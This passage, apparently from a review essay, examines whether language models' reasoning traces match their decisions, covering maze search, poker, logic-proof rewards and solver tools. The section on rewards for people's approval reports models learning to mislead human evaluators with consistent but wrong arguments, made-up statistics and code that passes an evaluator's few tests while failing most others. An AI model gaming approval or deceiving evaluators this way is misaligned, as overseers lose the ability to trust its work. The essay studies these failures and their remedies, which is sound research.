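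The researchers also trained the models with reinforcement learning on their answers. The accuracy of the cave-maze model that had trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces of the model trained on single-route mazes stayed about 98% valid.

A single wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid, so a small rise in the error rate per operation could have caused this fall in valid traces. If a trace has 400 operations, a rise from about 0.05% to 0.2% would be enough. The model may still have been following A* most of the time, but training on answers did not prevent such errors from becoming more common.

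These experiments show that a trace can help without making sense, but Valmeekam and colleagues do not claim that traces never have meaning. Models trained on ordinary text often respond to the content of their reasoning. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, replacing the chain with dots removed its benefit. Inserting a single reason to leave Einstein out usually kept him off lists of great scientists.

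### Rewards for people's approval

For many tasks no program can check the answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict which responses people will approve of, and its predictions serve as the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to wrong answers. (This is a different Wen from the co-author of ChessQA.)

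In one task, Llama 2 7B answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The programming reward only imitated human judgement, by checking whether the program passed the two simplest tests, but people judged the final results in both tasks:

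| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct, but it changed how the models argued for wrong answers. Before training, Llama sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

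The programs became harder to read and better at passing evaluators' tests. One passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of evaluator approval, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came from the approval reward and not from reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and the evaluators judged arguments written to persuade them. Training would not put the same pressure directly on a hidden reasoning trace that nobody rates.

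### Other explanations

The argument about training has several rivals, or at least additions, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models learn to state a procedure and to carry it out as two separate skills | The gap persists in larger models and reasoning models, and stating the rule does little to improve its use |
| Models learn a habit of caution | Most errors are in the cautious direction, and a ban on hedging reduces them |
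| Training doesn't penalise unused deliberation | Researchers can delete long passages without changing the answer |
| The models are simply not capable enough yet | Every kind of failure becomes rarer as models improve |

Zhang argues that explaining a calculation and doing it are separate skills in language models, and calls the condition "computational split-brain syndrome". In this account, training treats an explanation of multiplication and a problem such as 56 × 76 as unrelated pieces of text to predict, so nothing connects the explanation to the calculation. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems as instructions, equations and short stories, and compared how Llama 2 7B represented them internally. The instructions were grouped far from the equations and stories. But the test did not measure whether the instructions affected the calculations. Instructions use different words from equations,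 so the model might represent them differently even if the instructions guided its calculations.

Some behaviour fits this account. Gemma2 27B kept ignoring untried buttons after writing out a rule that required it to press them, and potemkin understanding is much the same pattern. Other results count against a fixed separation. Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied a rule half as often when explicitly told to apply it mechanically. In the self-contradiction test, o3-mini failed far less often than GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, which would be hard to do without carrying out procedures reliably. Zhang regards written reasoning as a way to work around the limitation without removing it. That may be true, but the difference may not matter much to a user who needs a correct answer.

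A habit of caution explains Haiku's rule-breaking quite well, but not much else. Other models answered questions they should have skipped under a heavy penalty, and some poker models used misread cards to justify aggressive bets. Caution affects the direction of some models' errors, but it does not explain why their analysis sounds expert.

A reward for accuracy and format alone does not penalize unused deliberation, so a correct attempt of 5,000 tokens scores the same as one of 500. Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning-model researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted in Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. The same article describes a 2025 study of open-weight models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. The unused lookahead in four-in-a-row may be another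 case.

The maze models also give this explanation some support. The length of the traces from the model trained on single-route mazes had almost no linear correlation with how much searching a maze required, although harder mazes tended to have somewhat longer traces. Given 100 trivial grids with no maze, the model solved only 5, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. This explanation accounts for text that doesn't influence the decision, but it doesn't explain why the decision is wrong.

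Limited capability is the explanation that fits the widest range of results. Newer models misread fewer poker cards, play far better chess and take fewer invalid shortcuts in proofs. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Quanta Magazine that a well-known set of reasoning failures that Apple researchers reported came from a training quirk, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

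Capability alone does not explain why a model writes better than it decides. In the poker experiment, the model's size stayed the same, but training on imitation and game results improved its style while its play got worse. The most plausible explanation is that training makes expert wording easy to learn, while capability determines how hard a problem must be before the model's decisions are worse than its writing. If so, stronger models should show the gap on harder problems, where fewer readers can detect it. GPT-5.3's predictable reraises in poker may be an example.

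### Why readers miss the problem

Zhang points out that people who can explain a procedure well can usually carry it out too. Readers who expect the same of a language model will trust its polished analysis too much. Suppose 90% of people's good decisions come with a polished analysis but only 30% of their bad ones do. If half of all decisions are good, a decision with a polished analysis has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, chance of being good. If a language model writes polished analyses for 80% of its bad decisions and the other rates stay the same, that chance is only 53%.

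*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how explanations affect trust. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, along with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence, Steyvers describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

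With the models' ordinary explanations, people were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 59–60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect judgment would give 100%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were higher for the correct one 75–78% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

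Most participants did not know enough to check the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

People also trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure", and the researchers calculated that matching such phrases to the model's own confidence would help people judge the answers. A reward based on approval could easily discourage honest hedging, because hedged answers seem less convincing even when the doubt is justified. Such a reward therefore probably didn't produce the cautious phrases in Haiku's poker traces.

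The explanations in this study were short, and the models wrote them after choosing their answers, so people might judge a full reasoning trace differently. But more expertise and effort do not necessarily solve the problem. Wen and colleagues recruited programming evaluators who were experienced in Python. These evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and ran slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

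## What narrows the gap: training, longer thinking and outside checks

If even experienced programmers miss more errors in polished work, careful reading is a weak remedy. Researchers have also tried to improve the decisions themselves, by training models differently, letting them think for longer, or connecting them to a program that calculates or checks part of the answer. Training and outside programs can target particular failures:

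| Failure | Remedy aimed at it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | A tool that supplies the fact | The model can still choose badly |
| Misapplied rule | A reward for valid steps, or code that applies the rule | A false premise can pass the check |
| Action differs from stated conclusion | A reward for agreement | Bad reasoning can agree with a bad action |
| Bad rule or strategy | A reward for good results, or a solver's move | The reasoning can remain unsound |
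| Text that did not produce the decision | A reward for text that affects the answer | The text can still be wrong |

Longer thinking is less specific. It gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but also more chances to make one.

### Training on the results of actions

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 on the games with unknown button payouts. At each move, the model wrote its own reasoning and then chose an action. The reward was the button's rescaled payout, with a penalty of 5 if the output contained no valid action. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

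Both models lost less reward after training. With ten buttons, the 2B model now tried about half of them, up from about 40%. It also copied the most frequent button in its history less often. When that button had appeared up to ten times, the model chose it in 35% of moves, down from 70%, but it still copied a lot when the button had appeared more often.

The 2B model improved even more at tic-tac-toe. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random player, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. A score of 0 means drawing on average, the best possible result against perfect play. The paper equates 0.15 with winning 15% of games, but the negative scores imply that losses count as −1, so 0.15 should be the share of games won minus the share lost. The model needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to do this well.

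The trained 2B model still explored too little, ignoring about half the buttons. When the reward included an extra point for each new button, the model tried 70% of them, but that fix requires knowing in advance which behaviour is missing. Training the 2B model to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule worked better. It then did about as well as the rule itself, with or without written reasoning. Imitation can evidently teach good decisions as well as style when the rule is simple and the examples cover 1.6 million moves. The poker model that learned mostly style had only about 5,000 examples.

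These results do not directly show that training closed the knowing–doing gap, because the original test of that gap used the 27B model. *PaperGuide* also tested a model trained to read scientific papers. When this model identified the right button, it pressed that button 50.3% of the time, up from 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, it still identified the right button less often than random guessing would.

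### Rewards for valid steps

Rewarding the steps can improve reasoning much more than rewarding the answer alone. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on 769 true-or-false logic puzzles. A model can often get such puzzles right by chance, even when its reasoning is invalid.

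In their method, called PRoSFI, the model writes each step in ordinary language and again as a short record. The record lists the premises the step uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion in formal logic. A prover, which is a program that checks logical deductions, then tests whether each conclusion follows. The rewards are:

- 1 for a right answer with every step verified
- 0.3 for a right answer with at least one unverified step
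- 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format
- 0 for anything else

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle: two are right and fully verified, four are right but have an unverified step, and two are wrong. If the reward were 1 for every right answer and 0.1 for every wrong one, all six right answers would have an advantage of about +0.6. Under PRoSFI, the two verified attempts have an advantage of +1.7, the four unverified ones −0.4 and the wrong ones −1.0. Training therefore makes right answers with unverified steps less likely. If none of the attempts passed every check, the right answers would still score above average, so the model can learn to answer correctly before it learns to reason soundly.

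These are the results on hard puzzles and on an extra set that was harder still:

| Puzzles and training | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, untrained | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Hard, answer reward | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard, PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| Extra, answer reward | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Extra, PRoSFI | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Among right answers to the hard puzzles, the share with sound reasoning rose from 24% to 82%, while accuracy barely changed. The language model GPT-OSS-120B judged soundness. The reward may not explain the whole increase, since only the PRoSFI model had to break its reasoning into small labelled steps. Still, the results strongly suggest that a model can learn to give right answers without learning to reason soundly, and that a different kind of training can largely fix this.

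Unlike most problems, the puzzles came with their premises already written in formal logic. In poker, a prover could confirm that an equity of 0.40 and pot odds of 0.25 justify a call under the stated rule, but it could not confirm that 0.40 is the right equity. Training with this kind of reward therefore corrects misapplied rules better than it corrects misread facts.

PRoSFI still gives the whole attempt one score, so a valid step can lose reward because of a bad one elsewhere. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring parts of an attempt separately. The model writes three arguments about a statement, one that it is true, one that it is false and one that the premises do not settle it, and then decides among them. Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify step by step, checks the first two. Each argument also earns a reward for agreeing with the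 final decision. Compared with the best earlier methods, average results on six sets of logic problems improved by 1.8% for Qwen3-8B, 6.4% for Qwen3-4B and 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the model could also use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs during the test, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

### Rewards for agreement

A simpler reward checks only whether the answer matches the reasoning. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. After training with rewards based on their answers, the models sometimes gave an answer that differed from the conclusion of their reasoning, or reasoned without reaching a conclusion. These mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. In mismatched cases, the final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied,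 so the models had probably learned ways to reach answers that didn't depend on the written reasoning.

CORA adds a reward from a small classifier that estimates whether the reasoning supports the answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced mismatches between reasoning and answer from 16.3% to 3.4% on one set of visual puzzles and from 12.5% to 2.5% on another, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The reward did not always help smaller models. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2-VL-2B's mismatches rose from 47.0% to 54.8%, and its accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write too little meaningful reasoning for the reward to work on.

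*CORA* concerns answers, but the same idea applies to actions. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a reward for agents that operate phones. The reward is lower when an agent writes that it will type but then clicks.

Reasoning can agree with a decision and still be unsound. A model that misreads its poker hand, concludes that it should fold and then folds would earn the full reward for agreement. A model could also earn it by adjusting its reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

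Yu and colleagues tried to make the reasoning affect the answer more by rewarding the two properties they had measured, causal importance and sufficiency. Adding either one to the answer reward generally improved both without reducing accuracy. Training on a few good examples before reinforcement learning also helped. On eight tasks where Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning had almost no effect on its answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left causal importance at about 0.05. Training the model first on 64 traces written by o3-mini raised it to about 0.4 and also improved accuracy.

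This looks like a better result than imitation achieved in poker. The reason may be that an example can include every step of rotating a grid of numbers, while the poker traces gave equities but not the steps for calculating them.

Training in games can also use information that players never see. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had models predict an opponent's intentions and next move, then rewarded predictions that matched what the opponent wrote and did. Performance across several games improved by 22.1% on average.

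### When longer thinking helps

More thinking helps most when the model can work out the answer in writing. In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, raising the response limit from 256 to 512 tokens during training brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

The poker experiment by weyxie, described in a personal blog post, had similar results with newer models. The toy games covered decisions made after the last shared card. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came close to equilibrium play and did well against both an opponent who adapted to them and a fixed strategy that they could exploit. They improved with more thinking. The post is informal and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect was.

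Written reasoning should help with this kind of problem because short calculations can solve parts of it. For example, a bet the size of the pot gives the opponent pot odds of 1/3, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. A model that writes this down can use it to choose how often to bluff.

### When longer thinking hurts

Reasoning can make results worse when a model has to guess a rule from examples. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed eight models short records of chess, Texas hold'em, dice and blackjack games and asked them to infer the rules, some standard and some invented. One invented chess piece moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

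Most models identified the standard rules over 90% of the time. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models, o3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time. In a hold'em example, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. After more than two and a half minutes of reasoning, o3 concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. That would explain why five different cards beat three of a kind, but it misses the requirement that the cards be consecutive primes.

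Jin and colleagues explain such failures with a simple model of how errors spread. At each step, the language model asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its belief. If the error is the distance between its belief and the truth, then:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise

Here α measures how relevant the question is, from −1 to 1, and γ is how far the model moves its belief in response. The noise represents mistakes in answering. If γ is 0.4, each step before noise removes 20% of the error when α is 0.5, and adds 20% when the question is misleading and α is −0.5. A model can therefore fail by asking the wrong questions, by answering them badly, or by stopping at the wrong time.

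Jin and colleagues also argue that the expected squared error falls at first and then rises as the reasoning continues. Steady noise alone would not cause this. Suppose the squared error starts at 100, α stays at 0.5, and noise adds 4 at each step. The expected error then falls to 68, then 47.5, and eventually levels off at about 11. It rises again only if something gets worse along the way. For example, if α then dropped to −0.5, the error would rise from about 11 to 20 after one step and 33 after two.

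The models seem to have failed mainly by answering smaller questions badly, rather than by stopping at the wrong time. Two people reviewed each failure from three of the reasoning models. Depending on the game and model, bad answers to a smaller question caused 79% to 95% of failures, and reasoning for too long or too short a time caused less than 8%. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits.

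Better prompts recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers gave the models a fixed sequence of steps (identify the pieces or cards, propose rules, then test them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes improved accuracy on several invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%, and usually put the reasoning models ahead of the others. The token limit alone helped only moderately, so the method of reasoning seems to matter more here than its length. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its poker rule half as often when told to apply it mechanically.

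Size may explain part of the original difference. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters and a third was Grok 3 Mini, while the comparison models were much larger. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is fairer, but GPT-4o also judged every answer, including its own. The results show that reasoning can hurt, but not that it usually does, and all eight models are now old.

### Letting a solver decide

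An outside program can improve decisions even if the model's own judgement stays the same. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* introduces ToolPoker, which trains Qwen2.5-7B to query a poker solver before acting. One query returns the solver's recommended action, the equities and the hands each player is likely to hold. The model first learns to imitate examples that include these queries, then earns rewards for choosing the solver's action, following the format and using the tool correctly.

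These are the results in chips over 100 games of Limit Texas Hold'em against each program:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | NFSP | DQN | DMC | Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −53.5 | −188.0 | −144.0 | −101.0 |
| Trained without tools | −77.5 | −82.5 | −80.5 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | +60.5 | +63.0 | +61.5 | −5.0 |

According to the paper, occasional errors in using the tool caused the small loss to Deep CFR. Luck could just as easily explain it, because a single game can be worth so much.

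ToolPoker's reasoning also received nearly perfect scores for principles, facts and consistency. But the solver now makes the decision, and the model requests, copies and explains it. The solver chooses the action by a long numerical calculation, not by weighing the considerations in the explanation. A trace can therefore be accurate, expert and consistent with the action without describing how the solver chose it. Such a trace may be fine for a player who wants good moves, but it is poor evidence that the model can make similar decisions without a solver.

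Other tools take over less of the decision. If a tool lists the legal chess moves, the model still has to choose one, and if code applies written rules, the model still has to read the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests having a model write an algorithm and an external interpreter run it. This prevents mistakes in carrying out the steps, but the algorithm can still be wrong.

A model can also treat a solver's strategy as advice. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the equilibrium strategy for its situation, an estimate of the opponent's style and notes on what it may have overlooked in similar past games. The model then makes its own choice, so it can try to exploit a weak opponent, which equilibrium play does not do.

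Over 360 games of Leduc Hold'em against six styles of opponent, the model won an average of 0.78 chips per game on its own, 0.95 with only equilibrium advice and 1.14 with the full system. An equilibrium program playing alone won 0.91. If the result of one game has a standard deviation of 4 chips, which is plausible, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the ranking is uncertain. In a 60-game match against the version with only equilibrium advice, the full system lost 2.97 chips per game. Giving the model more freedom to depart from the solver's strategy may help against weak players but hurt against stronger ones.

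### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a separate program can check an entire argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how one such program, Lean, reduces the need for mathematicians to check each other's proofs by hand. A large batch of work is hard to check by hand. OpenAI, for example, released 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematics problems and withdrew three preprints a day later, according to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research. Once Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how polished the accompanying prose is, but someone must still check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Most everyday decisions have no such checker. A program can check the arithmetic in a business plan, but it cannot prove that customers will buy the product.
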